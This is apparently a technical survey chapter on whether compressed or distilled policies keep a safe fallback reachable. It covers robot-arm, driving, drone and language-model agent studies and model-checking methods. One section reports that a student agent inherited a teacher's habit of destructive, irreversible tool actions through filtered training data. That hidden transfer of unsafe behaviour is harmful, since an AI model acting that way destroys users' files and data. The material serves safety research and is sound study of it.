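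Copying does not make a rare trap easier to find. Among the trap student's runs that are still working after 20 steps, about one in 139 is in W′. For a 95% chance of including one in W′, engineers need about 415 such checkpoints, which takes about 3,400 runs, slightly more than the 3,000 in the 200-step test. They could avoid nearly all this effort by starting the simulator directly in W′, but they would have to suspect W′ already and know that the student can get there.

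### Branching tests of language models

A tester can copy a language model's state by supplying the same text again. Two studies from 2026 use this to examine how models continue from the middle of a solution.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied which solutions a small model can learn from. They cut each of 1,000 verified solutions at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had the student model write four continuations from each cut, or twelve per solution. "Prefix recovery" is the share of these continuations that reach a correct answer. Half the solutions were "fragile", meaning the smallest student had a low estimated chance of success on them, and the other half were "robust".

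| Student's size | All solutions | Fragile half | Robust half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| 4 billion | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

For the smallest student, the gap between the halves fell from 66 percentage points after the earliest cut to 23 after the latest, so that student could often finish a fragile solution once it had most of the steps. Because Li and colleagues selected solutions from the two extremes, the averages do not describe a typical set of problems. They also tested the students before distillation, to decide which kind of training to use, so the results do not show what distillation preserves.

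The sample for each solution is also small. *Beyond Imitation* treats failure at all three cuts as a sign that the solution lies outside what the student can continue. But at 95% confidence, twelve failures in twelve attempts are consistent with an average success rate of up to 22%, and four failures in four attempts at a single cut are consistent with a rate of up to 53%. A low score can show that a student rarely recovers, but it doesn't settle a possibility property, which depends on whether the student can recover at all.

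In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed 200 states in which a 9-billion-parameter student had made an error on mathematics competition tasks. From each state they ran two sets of branches with the same remaining budget. In one set the 27-billion-parameter teacher continued after the error, and in the other they undid the error and resampled.

A state counted as recoverable if the teacher succeeded in at least half of the continuations. It counted as "irreversible-but-avoidable" if at most a quarter of the continuations succeeded but at least half of the branches without the error did. This gave 65 recoverable states, 34 irreversible-but-avoidable ones and 101 ambiguous ones.

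In the 34 irreversible-but-avoidable states, every recorded branch without the error succeeded and every continuation failed. The definition implies some advantage for undoing the error, but not a complete split. In the recoverable states, continuing after the error succeeded 18.5 percentage points more often on average than undoing it. Disagreement between student and teacher was a poor predictor of the better option, scoring 0.392 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A score based on separate branches from the same states reached 1, but it required extra teacher runs for every state.

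Jiang and colleagues then used the labels to decide which parts of the student's runs to train on. The resulting student solved 57.8% of 30 new competition tasks, compared with 51.7% for the best alternative. During training, it had the highest success rate and the lowest agreement with its teacher. The comparison was unequal, though, because this student used about three times as many teacher tokens as the alternatives.

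The two experiments measure different parts of what AG EF fallback requires. Li and colleagues let the student continue, but from text that was already on the way to a correct answer. Jiang and colleagues started from the student's errors but let the teacher continue, so they measured something closer to recoverability by another controller. A test of AG EF fallback would need the student itself to continue from the states it gets into, and it would need a different criterion for success. Both studies count a correct answer as success, but whether a model can still solve its problem does not show whether it can stop safely or hand the task back.

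### Bounded behavioural indistinguishability

Engineers can also ask how well anyone could tell student and teacher apart. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, adapts a game from cryptography for this purpose. A challenger secretly picks the teacher or the student with equal probability. An adversary sends up to q prompts, sees the answers and guesses which model wrote them. It may choose each prompt in the light of earlier answers, and it must stay within a computational budget t. The adversary's advantage is

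|Pr(correct guess) − ½|,

which is 0 for guessing and ½ for certainty. The student is (ε, q, t, 𝔸)-indistinguishable from the teacher if no adversary in the class 𝔸 has an advantage above ε on a stated distribution of prompts.

Hasan studied two teacher-student pairs of small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, using 5,000 prompts in ten categories. He trained each student on its teacher's answers to 4,000 of the prompts and tested it on the other 1,000. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning, training raised the average similarity between the students' and teachers' answers by 0.074 for Qwen, to 0.862, and by 0.060 for Llama, to 0.874.

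Most of the adversaries were classifiers trained to recognise the teacher's answers. Distillation made this harder, though how much varied by classifier. One classifier distinguished the distilled Llama student's answers from its teacher's with 49.9% accuracy, no better than guessing, and another did so with 54.5% accuracy. A further adversary was a language model that was given both answers to a Qwen prompt and had to pick the teacher's. Its advantage fell from 0.158 before distillation to 0.081 after. These figures cover only the prompts on which it picked the same answer in both presentation orders, which were 64% of prompts before distillation and 53% after.

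Safety-related behaviour improved less steadily than similarity of meaning. As the number of training prompts for the Qwen student increased from 500 to 4,000, similarity rose at every stage, but agreement with the teacher on whether to refuse dipped at one point and rose only from 86.1% to 87.6% overall. On prompts near the boundary of what is safe to answer, the language-model judge did little better than chance, yet a classifier identified the Qwen student more accurately there (58.3%) than in any other category. Hasan therefore recommends measuring decisions such as refusing or warning the user separately.

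A low advantage means that the adversaries tried so far could not reliably separate the two models on these prompts within these budgets. Stronger adversaries or human experts might still do so, and Hasan does not claim that a low advantage makes the models identical. The definition requires an upper limit on the advantage of every adversary in the class, while an experiment with a few adversaries only estimates how well those few do. Such an experiment can provide evidence that a student is distinguishable, but it can't establish a value of ε for the whole class.

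Even a proven ε would not settle whether AG EF fallback holds. Suppose an adversary with unlimited computing power watches 1,000 runs of either the machine's teacher or the trap student that rushes with probability 0.0001. If each run stops after 20 steps, the adversary's best possible advantage is only about 0.012, although one of the two policies has a trap. If the runs may last 200 steps, it rises to about 0.32.

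## What experiments on compressed policies have found

Most experiments on compressed policies run the student and count how often it finishes a task or breaks a rule within a fixed time. Such time-limited probabilities cannot settle AG EF fallback (whether the system can still reach a fallback state from every reachable state), but the experiments can show where and how students fail. The most detailed experiments date from 2026 and involve a robot arm, a simulated car and language-model agents.

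### A robot arm that passed its offline checks

Octo-Base is a general-purpose robot policy that turns camera images and a task description into arm movements. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) cut it from 12 layers to 8 and trained this smaller student to reproduce the original model's internal activations along with recorded robot actions. The compression was mild, since the student kept 86% of the parameters and ran only 8% faster.

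On 600 held-out recorded trajectories, the student predicted gripper commands with 99.6% of the teacher's accuracy, and its error in the direction of movement matched the teacher's (a ratio of 1.000). Jia then ran both policies in a simulation where the arm had to put an eggplant in a basket. The teacher succeeded in 40 of 72 trials and the student in none.

For 24 of the trials, Jia counted how often each policy completed each stage of the task. The table includes two versions of the student that received further training.

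| Policy | Moved the object | Grasped it | Kept hold of it | Brought it to the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 20 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Student | 18 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Student, 5,000 more steps on the same data | 19 | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Student, 5,000 more steps with added data from similar tasks | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

The student was somewhat worse at moving and grasping, and it failed completely at carrying. Every time it grasped the object, it held on for at least five steps, so the failure occurred between holding the object and reaching the basket.

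The last two rows show the first two remedies Jia tried. More of the same training did not help, even after 10,000 steps. Adding recorded data from similar tasks brought the student's overall statistics closer to the teacher's (the gap in how often it closed the gripper shrank from 0.161 to 0.065) but produced no successes.

The other two remedies changed the student's commands directly. In four trials that Jia examined, the student's vertical commands were on average 6.7 mm per step lower than the teacher's, and the gap was widest in the last third of the run. Jia therefore added a fixed upward correction to every command, testing six sizes from 2 to 20 mm. With each size, the student succeeded at most once in 36 trials. The same corrections cut the teacher's successes from 19 to 3 at 6 mm and to none at 8 mm. Finally, Jia limited how far down the arm could move after the gripper closed.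 The student still grasped the object but succeeded at most twice in 36 trials, as it had without the limit.

The repair that worked used 324 successful runs of the teacher in the same simulation. Jia replaced half of each training batch with data from these runs and kept every other setting the same. On starting layouts that the runs did not include, the repaired student succeeded in 18 of 36 trials and the teacher in 17. A control student with the same extra training but no teacher runs never succeeded more than once in 36 trials. An eight-layer network is therefore large enough for this task. But with only 36 trials per policy, the repaired student could still be 20 percentage points worse than its teacher.

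Jia thinks the original student lacked training on the states it reaches in the simulation. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the added data differed from the original data in several ways at once: they came from the simulation, showed only successes and contained the teacher's own actions. Because they were collected from the teacher's runs, they also may not include the states that the failing student reached through its own mistakes. The study covers one policy, one task and one simulator.

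Jia measured the probability of reaching a goal within 120 steps, which compression reduced to nearly zero. The student succeeded in none of 72 trials, which puts its success rate below about 4% with 95% confidence but does not show that success is impossible. In a separate set of 36 trials, the unrepaired student succeeded once, which proves that it could still reach the basket from at least one starting layout.

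### Compressing a driving policy stage by stage

Jia tested one finished student. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, tested a policy after each stage of compression. Their policy drives a small car in the Gym-Duckietown simulator. Its input is 29 numbers that summarise what the camera has shown, such as the car's position in the lane and the distance to a stop line. There were five tasks:

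- following the lane on a small loop;
- following it on a large loop;
- driving the large loop with crossing pedestrians;
- stopping at a stop sign and then driving on;
- handling both pedestrians and the stop sign.

Each version drove every task eight times. To pass a task, a version had to stay within fixed limits on collisions, lane failures, stop violations and unfinished runs, and could not perform much worse than the original.

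Pruning cut the network's two hidden layers from 256 units to 64 and removed 91.6% of its parameters. Irfan and colleagues then tried several ways of restoring the pruned network and compressing it further.

| Version | First three tasks | Two stop-sign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned | fails | fails |
| Pruned, then 8-bit | fails | fails |
| Pruned, then distilled on the combined task only | fails | passes |
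| Pruned, then distilled on all five tasks | passes | passes |
| Pruned, distilled on all five, then 16-bit | passes | passes |
| Pruned, distilled on all five, then 8-bit | passes | fails by never driving on |
| Pruned, distilled on all five, then retrained for 8-bit | passes | fails by driving through the stop line |
| Original network in 8-bit | passes | passes |

Distillation restored abilities that pruning had removed, but how many depended on the training data. The two distilled students had the same teacher, loss and training budget. One trained only on states from the combined task. It could stop and drive on, even in the separate stop-sign task, which its data left out, but it could not follow a lane on the simpler tasks. The other trained on 62,176 states from all five tasks and passed everything.

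Converting this successful student to 8-bit numbers undid part of the repair. The car stopped correctly about 0.2 m before the line, but in five of eight runs of the stop-sign task it stayed there, with the network commanding zero speed, until time ran out. Training the network to tolerate 8-bit rounding produced the opposite error, and the car drove through the line in four of eight runs of the stop-sign task and seven of eight runs of the combined task. Near the line, a small change in the input must switch the policy from driving to waiting and back. Irfan and colleagues suggest that rounding shifted these switching points, though they did not examine the networks' internals.

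The controls show that 8-bit numbers are not harmful in themselves. The original network could still perform all five tasks after the same conversion, and so could the small student in 16-bit form. The failure appeared when 8-bit rounding was applied to a network already narrowed by pruning. Irfan and colleagues also distilled a version and retrained it for 8-bit, using only the combined task. They list failures for it only on the first three tasks, so even a narrow 8-bit network can apparently stop and drive on if it has fewer other tasks to learn.

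Judging the compressed policies by how closely their actions matched the original's would have led to the wrong choices. The car that drove through stop lines scored better on this measure than the one that waited forever, and the 8-bit version of the original network failed the check even though it completed every driving task.

With only eight runs, a version that finishes all of them could still have a true failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence, so "passes" means only that no large loss appeared. The network is also very small, with 6,210 parameters after pruning, and the results may not carry over to larger policies.

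The frozen car kept the universal property "never drive through the stop line". If waiting behind the line counts as the fallback, the car also does not violate AG EF fallback, because it is already there. But it may violate AG (stopped ⇒ EF driving), which requires that driving again is possible whenever the car is stopped. A run of 2,700 steps does not prove this violation, because a later change in the car's input might start it moving again. A repeat of the complete state would prove it if nothing in the system were random.

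### Larger robot policies after pruning

Pruning does similar damage to much larger networks. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) pruned robot policies that combine vision, language and action, removing half the weights in the pruned layers. Language models usually lose only a few points of accuracy when pruned this much. The success rate of OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm, fell from 85.2% to zero, and the share of its runs with a safety violation rose from 33.4% to as much as 51.6%. The success rate of NaVILA, which steers walking robots, fell from 43% to zero, and with one pruning method every run included a collision.

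Jabbour and colleagues found a likely reason in the weights. In the robot policies, a layer's effect is spread over many directions, so small weights matter more than in language models, where most of the effect comes from a few dominant directions that survive when small weights are removed. Their repair, which needs no training, stores a compact approximation of what pruning removed and adds it back when the network runs. On navigation, this restored 44% success and brought violations slightly below the original level. On arm tasks, average success rose from 3.6% to only 40.4%, although violations came within 1.5 percentage points of the original.

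Training can also restore heavily pruned policies. In *SPAR*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed about two thirds of a 3.37-billion-parameter robot policy, then used reinforcement learning to recover its performance on manipulation tasks.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that setting individual weights to zero cannot worsen a certified limit on how much disturbed observations can harm a policy's performance. This does not contradict the failures above, because a policy can become less sensitive by ignoring its inputs. With every weight at zero, a network's action depends only on its fixed offsets, so no sensor error can change it. If that action is *work*, the machine never retires, and the fallback is lost completely even though the theorem holds.

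### Unsafe habits that pass through filtered data

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as commands that archive or delete a file. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether such an agent can inherit a habit that does not appear in its training data. They trained a teacher, a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files. A filter discarded every plan that contained any of 25 destructive word patterns or named a destructive tool. They then trained the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining plans.

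Dang and colleagues then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could choose a destructive or a harmless tool. The student's first substantive action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Two controls show that the teacher's habit explains only part of this difference. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials. For a closer control, Dang and colleagues trained a teacher on the same 150 tasks but replaced each destructive tool with a reversible one. Its students chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. The trained teachers write much shorter plans than the original model. Students that copy this style act without looking around first, and some of their actions happen to be destructive.

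In another test, the agents could inspect files and accounts freely, and their tool calls took effect. The student of the deletion-prone teacher still chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of episodes, 20.0 points more than the closer control, while both controls were now within two points of the original model. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the closer control and 6.4% for the original model.

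The size of the effect is uncertain because it varied greatly between training runs. Three students that differed only in their random seeds and those of their teachers had single-turn rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Running 1,500 trials gives precise rates for these three students, but not for a student from another training run. Removing even one plan from the training data raised the lowest rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. That plan was the only one of 1,200 that a language-model auditor flagged after the word filter had run, and removing it did not lower the average rate.

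Although the students' default behaviour had changed, they usually still obeyed explicit prohibitions. When the prompt forbade destruction, all but one group of students violated the ban in at most 3% of trials, and the exception violated it in 14.1%.

The share of episodes that end in destruction measures the probability of irreversible harm. If the fallback needs a file to be intact, deleting the only copy leaves the system in a state from which the fallback cannot recover it. The original model sometimes did this too, so distillation made an existing failure more likely.

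### Distillation that removed violations

Distillation can also improve an agent. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model in the cloud. For example, a small model might have to delete old files but keep any that are under a legal hold.

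Experiments have found that a correct decision can lead to a later wrong one. In each test, a guard handled ten items, the seventh of which was restricted. The third was either an ordinary item or a look-alike that resembled the restricted item but was no longer restricted. In all 13 models tested, a guard that had correctly acted on the look-alike was more likely to act on the restricted item later. In the most affected model, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%.

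To correct this, Tian and colleagues trained eleven of the guards to copy another model that rarely made the mistake. Every training conversation contained both a restricted item and a look-alike, so the guards saw that model act on the look-alike and withhold the restricted item. On new examples of the same kinds of task, each of the eleven avoided a violation in at least 99.9% of runs. They also acted on look-alikes at least as often as before, so they were not refusing everything.

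Both the teacher and the choice of examples mattered. For three of the students, the table shows the share of runs without a violation after a look-alike.

| Student | Before distillation | Full method | Training without look-alikes | Actions of an affected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 100% | 93.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 36.5% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 81.8% | 100% | 42.1% | 38.5% |

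The property must hold in every case, and the experiment estimates how often the guards violate it. All the items were synthetic. The improvement carried over to two new kinds of task for most students, but not all. Even a low remaining violation rate can matter, because a cloud agent may repeat a request after a refusal. If each attempt has a 5% chance of causing a violation, at least one violation is more likely than not over 14 independent attempts.

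### Where the results agree and conflict

In each of the language-model studies, distillation passed on the teacher's tendencies, making students less safe when the teacher had an unsafe habit and safer when the teacher was safer. A student's resemblance to its teacher is therefore reassuring only if the teacher has the required property.

The findings are harder to reconcile on what the data must contain. Irfan and colleagues recovered all five driving tasks only with data from all five, and Tian and colleagues needed look-alikes for the full effect. Yet Dang and colleagues passed on a preference for deletion through data with no deletions. Tendencies may transfer more easily between related models. The deletion rate rose by 34.3 points when teacher and student started from the same Llama model, but by 9.3 points when the student was a Qwen model. In the guard study, the two Qwen students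 of a Qwen teacher gained most of the benefit without look-alikes, while the unrelated granite model got worse. Three students are too few to test this explanation.

Findings also differ on whose runs should supply the training states. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared the options for a language model whose teacher had learned safe behaviour from the start of its training. It measured how much more often attacks succeeded after further training on mathematics problems. Distillation on the student's own texts preserved the teacher's resistance best, while distillation on other texts could leave the student less resistant than ordinary safety training did. But Jia's robot and the guards both recovered with the teacher's runs. A student may need its own runs less when its tasks are short or when the teacher's runs already contain the difficult decisions.

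The amount of compression did not reliably predict the damage. The robot arm's policy lost 14% of its parameters and almost never finished its task, while the car's policy lost 91.6% and, after suitable distillation, passed all five. Farooq and Iqbal replaced whole drone networks with trees, which hardly changed the probability of a collision.

### Has anyone measured AG EF fallback?

No published experiment appears to have checked AG EF fallback in the same closed loop before and after distillation. Several have come close.

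The study closest to this question is Gross and Spieker's *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), which examines pruning. They built the Markov chain of every state a policy could reach, used a model checker to compute exact probabilities, then pruned the network and repeated the calculation. In an obstacle-avoidance task, cutting the network's connections to one position input reduced the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi task, the probability of completing two jobs stayed at 1 after they cut the connections to the passenger's horizontal position.

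In a finite chain, a goal that the system reaches with probability 1 must remain reachable from every state it can visit on the way. So if the reported 1 in the taxi result is exact and the taxi's record of two completed jobs is permanent, the goal was reachable from every state the taxi could visit (AG EF goal), both before and after pruning. This result covers a pruned network and a finished task, rather than a distilled network and a safe fallback. To check whether a distilled policy always keeps a safe fallback reachable, the same method would need only that policy and the formula P≥1 [ G P>0 [ F fallback ] ].

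*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) covers distilled policies. One of its model checks computes the probability that a pendulum fails to reach a safe region and stay there before the episode ends. This measures probable exit with a deadline but does not show whether the region stays reachable from every state.

Work on aircraft collision avoidance comes close to testing recoverability. The ACAS X system stores its decisions in large tables, which engineers have compressed into neural networks. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) studied a simplified version that tells pilots to climb or descend. They called an instruction "safeable" if a later instruction could still prevent a collision. They then used a solver to search for inputs where the networks gave an unsafeable instruction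 although a safeable one existed, and found 3,957 such cases in 42,032 searches.

Each case resembles what Schmalz and Jain call a fault, a decision that gives up a guarantee that was still available. But some cases may be harmless, because the solver searched all inputs in the chosen regions, whether or not an aircraft would reach them, and those regions were slightly larger than the truly unsafe ones. The searches also covered only the networks, so they do not show whether an error came from compression or was already in the table.

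Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, included the aircraft's motion in their analysis. They found that the compressed networks allowed collisions even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight. This refutes a universal property of the student, AG ¬collision (no possible run ever reaches a collision), but does not concern a fallback.

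For language models, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how often the student and the teacher could still reach a correct answer from points along the student's own attempts. In failed attempts at problems that the teacher could usually solve from the start, the teacher's chance of reaching a correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.29, and the student's fell from 0.34 to 0.10. Unlike the branching tests in the previous section, this test lets the student continue from states it gets into. However, it measures an average chance of success, which can fall a long way even if a correct answer can still be reached from every state.

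### An experiment that would measure it

The taxi task would suit a direct test, because a taxi without fuel is a natural dead end. We could define the fallback as standing at the gas station and proceed as follows:

1. Train a teacher and confirm by model checking that its closed loop satisfies AG EF fallback.
2. Distil many students from it, varying the loss, the source of the states, the size of the network and the random seed. Include an exact copy of the teacher as a control.
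3. Build each student's closed loop, including any memory, and work backwards from the fallback to find every state with a route to it. The student fails if it can reach any other state.
4. For each failure, compute the probability that the student gets into such a state. Check whether another controller could still reach the fallback from there, and whether the teacher would.
5. Compare the results with each student's fidelity, return and performance in ordinary test runs.

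Step 4 distinguishes between two kinds of failure. A taxi that has run out of fuel has left the recoverable set, while one that has fuel but circles forever could still recover, though its own policy never takes it out of the loop.

The teacher and students should always take their top-scoring action. If they sampled from a softmax instead, the formula would have the same truth value for all of them. To study sampled policies, we would also need to compute the chance of reaching the fallback by a deadline.

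The number of students matters more than the number of runs, because the model checker examines all runs of each student at once. If 60 students trained independently by the same method all kept the property, the rule of three would limit that method's failure rate to about 5%. With three students, as in the deletion study, the limit would be 63%.

No one can build a complete model of this kind for a large robot policy or a language-model agent, but we can build a partial one in a simulator. In Jia's task, we could save the state each time the student grasps the object, then let the student and the teacher each continue many times from that point. The fallback might be to put the object down and return the arm to rest. We would be adapting the replay method of Jiang and colleagues, who compared continuations after a student's errors, by checking for a safe stop instead of a correct answer.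 If the teacher often reaches the fallback from a saved state and the student never does, the student has probably lost the ability to stop safely from there. If neither reaches it, the state may be one from which no controller can, and we would need to try other controllers to find out.

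## Verifying the student directly

Engineers who have a model of the environment can verify the student without relying on a guarantee about its teacher. They compute the closed loop that the student forms with the environment and check AG EF fallback on it. This check is valid however closely the student copies its teacher. It takes a few lines for the small machine, but a policy with millions of reachable states requires approximations, and some approximations that are sound for "never crash" give wrong answers for "can always reach the fallback".

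### Building the policy-induced chain

The Markov chain of a policy and its environment is called the policy-induced chain. A program can build it outwards from the start state:

1. Put the start state on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and query the policy for its action probabilities there.
3. For each action with positive probability, look up the possible next states in the MDP and record the transitions.
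4. Add any next state that is new to the list, and return to step 2 until the list is empty.

A model checker then checks the finished chain against the formula. COOL-MC, which Gross used for the bridge-maintenance policy, works this way, with Storm as the model checker. COOL-MC needs only the policy's outputs, so it can handle any network, and it explores only states that the policy can reach.

We can run the procedure by hand on the trap student that retires in W with probability 0.1, works with probability 0.89 and rushes with probability 0.01. The list starts with W. The query there returns these three probabilities, and the model of the machine gives the next states F, W and W′. F and W′ are new, so both go on the list. Querying them adds no new states, because the machine never leaves F or W′, so the list is empty after three queries.

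| From | To W | To W′ | To F |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| W′ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model checker evaluates AG EF fallback from the inside out. To find the states that satisfy EF fallback, it starts with the set {F} and keeps adding states that have a transition into the set. It adds W, which leads to F, but never adds W′, which leads only to itself. AG requires every state in the chain to satisfy EF fallback, so the formula fails because of W′. The step from W to W′ is the counterexample. The student's probability of reaching the fallback, calculated from the same chain, is about 0.91.

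The same three queries would find the trap even if the student rushed with probability 10⁻¹², because the network's output gives an action's probability whether or not the action ever happens. Engineers who ran the student instead needed about 3,000 runs of up to 200 steps just to have a good chance of noticing something unusual, even when it rushed with probability 0.0001.

### Language models as policies

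*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to language models. The program describes only the current state in each prompt, so the policy has no memory. A parser extracts an action from the model's answer or substitutes a default action if it finds none. A fixed random seed ensures the same prompt always gets the same answer.

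They tested five small open models on three tasks: crossing a slippery frozen lake without falling into a hole, driving a taxi without running out of fuel, and trading shares without going bankrupt. The table gives the exact probability of each failure, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Policy | Falls into the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
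| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The language models' chains had between 4 and 691 states, and almost all of the time was spent querying the models. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours to build a 17-state chain for the lake. None of the others needed more than 14 seconds for that task.

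Mistral got a perfect score on the lake with a policy that never reaches the goal. The lake is a 4 × 4 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, so any route to the goal passes through at least seven cells. Mistral's chain has only four states, so it cannot contain the goal. A policy that always answered "up" and slid back and forth along the top row would produce exactly the same four states and ten transitions. The chain satisfies AG ¬water but fails EF goal. Gross and colleagues checked only the probability of reaching a bad state, although their tool also accepts nested formulas, which would have revealed this failure.

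Each result holds for one combination of model, prompt, parser and seed. A model that samples its answers could choose other actions in the same states, so building the chain would require the probability of every action. The software that ran the models did not provide those probabilities. An agent that remembers its conversation is even harder to verify, because the state must include the conversation so far.

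### Drone teams checked through decision trees

The number of joint states in a system of communicating agents grows exponentially with the number of agents. Farooq and Iqbal dealt with this by distilling the neural policies into decision trees and checking the trees. In their main experiment, five drones had 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone could move or stay, and send one of 128 messages to the drones within range.

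They first computed up to 50 features for each decision, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received. Trees given only the 14 raw observations matched the networks on 78.2% of decisions, while trees given all the features reached the 97.9% that made the Hε bound useless. Each tree had about 1,800 branching points and was fitted to 100,000 recorded decisions. A translator rewrote every test in the trees as a condition on whole-number variables in the PRISM modelling language.

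Farooq and Iqbal checked the five drones in pairs to avoid building a joint model of all of them. A collision involves two drones, so the probability of any collision is at most the sum of the probabilities for the ten pairs. The other three drones still influence each pair, so each pair's model treats their behaviour as random, with frequencies measured in 1,000 separate runs.

Of 18 PCTL properties, 16 held, including all five safety properties. The other two failed because the trees did not capture all three targets often enough and the drones specialised in different roles with probability 68.8%, below the required 75%. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes to see whether the results also held for them.

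| Property | Required | Trees, by model checking | Networks, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep their minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
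| Drones capture a target together | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

Farooq and Iqbal model-check the student trees, then rely on simulation to extend the guarantee to the teacher networks. An engineer who flew the drones with the trees would not need the simulation. The networks did slightly better than the trees in all six comparisons, but nothing in the method ensures this. Farooq and Iqbal describe the differences in the three safety rows as within their 95% margins, but the differences are slightly larger than those margins, so they are probably real rather than sampling noise. One reason they are small is that only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when another drone was within two cells.

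Checking took longer as the team grew.

| Drones | States | Total time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 142,000 | 18 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 1.28 million | 52 minutes | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes | 12.4 GB |

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge three approximations, including the distillation itself and the measured frequencies for the other drones. They estimate that the frequencies could be wrong by up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, which adds up to 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. They call the resulting total well below the 1% limit on collisions, but 1.68 points alone exceeds that limit. The worst case seems unlikely, since the pairwise estimate for seven drones was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% found in simulation.

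The last approximation is at tree leaves where the recorded decisions were mixed. There the model takes the tree's action with a probability equal to the share of decisions that agree with it, 0.94 on average, and otherwise picks a different action at random. Removing this randomness changes the collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%. It could change the result for AG EF fallback, which requires that fallback be reachable from every reachable state, from true to false, because a random action might open a path to fallback that neither the tree nor the network ever takes. None of the 18 properties has this form. The closest is a 2% limit on the probability of deadlock.

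### Merging states

If a closed loop has too many states to list, a program can merge similar states into one abstract state and check the smaller model. The program usually draws a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B if at least one state in A has a step into B. The abstract model then simulates the student, so every universal property that holds for the model also holds for the student.

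The trap student shows how an abstract model can satisfy a possibility property that the student itself violates. The student's closed loop has three states, W, W′ and F. Merging W and W′, which carry the same label, gives an abstract state M with a transition to itself and, because W has one, a transition to F. The fallback is reachable from every state of this two-state model, so AG EF fallback holds, even though it fails for the student. The model allows a run from W to W′ and then to F, but only W has a transition to F, and the student can no longer reach F once it is in W′.

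Checking the abstract model cannot refute AG EF fallback either. The model may contain a dead end that the student never reaches, because the path to it is pieced together in the same way. The check can refute plain EF fallback, because if the abstract model has no path to the fallback, the student has none either.

#### Transitions that may and must exist

Keeping two kinds of transition solves this problem. There is a *may* transition from A to B if some state in A has a step into B, and a *must* transition if every state in A has one. In the merged model of the trap student, the transition from M to itself is a must transition, because both W and W′ can stay in M. The transition from M to F is only a may transition, because W′ has no step into F.

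A model checker can then give one of three answers:

- EF fallback is true in an abstract state if a path of must transitions leads from there to the fallback, false if not even a path of may transitions does, and otherwise unknown.
- AG p is true if p is true in every state that may transitions can reach, false if must transitions lead to a state where p is false, and otherwise unknown.

A path of must transitions always corresponds to a real path in the student, because every state in A has a step into B, and every state in B has the next step. In M, the only path to the fallback uses a may transition, so EF fallback is unknown there, and so is AG EF fallback. To resolve this, we split M into W and W′ again. EF fallback is then false in W′, and a must transition leads there from W, so AG EF fallback becomes false.

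The method can also prove the property without listing every state. Suppose the machine's state includes a temperature with 1,000 possible values, and the student retires with positive probability at all of them. We can merge the 1,000 working states into one abstract state. Each working state has a step to F, so the merged state has a must transition to F. These two abstract states are enough to prove AG EF fallback.

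The result can be "unknown" even when nothing is wrong with the student. If the student parked the machine in one dock at low temperatures and in another at high ones, every working state would have an exit, but there would be no must transition to either dock. We could merge the docks as well, or let a must transition lead to a set of abstract states, meaning that every state in A has a step into at least one of them.

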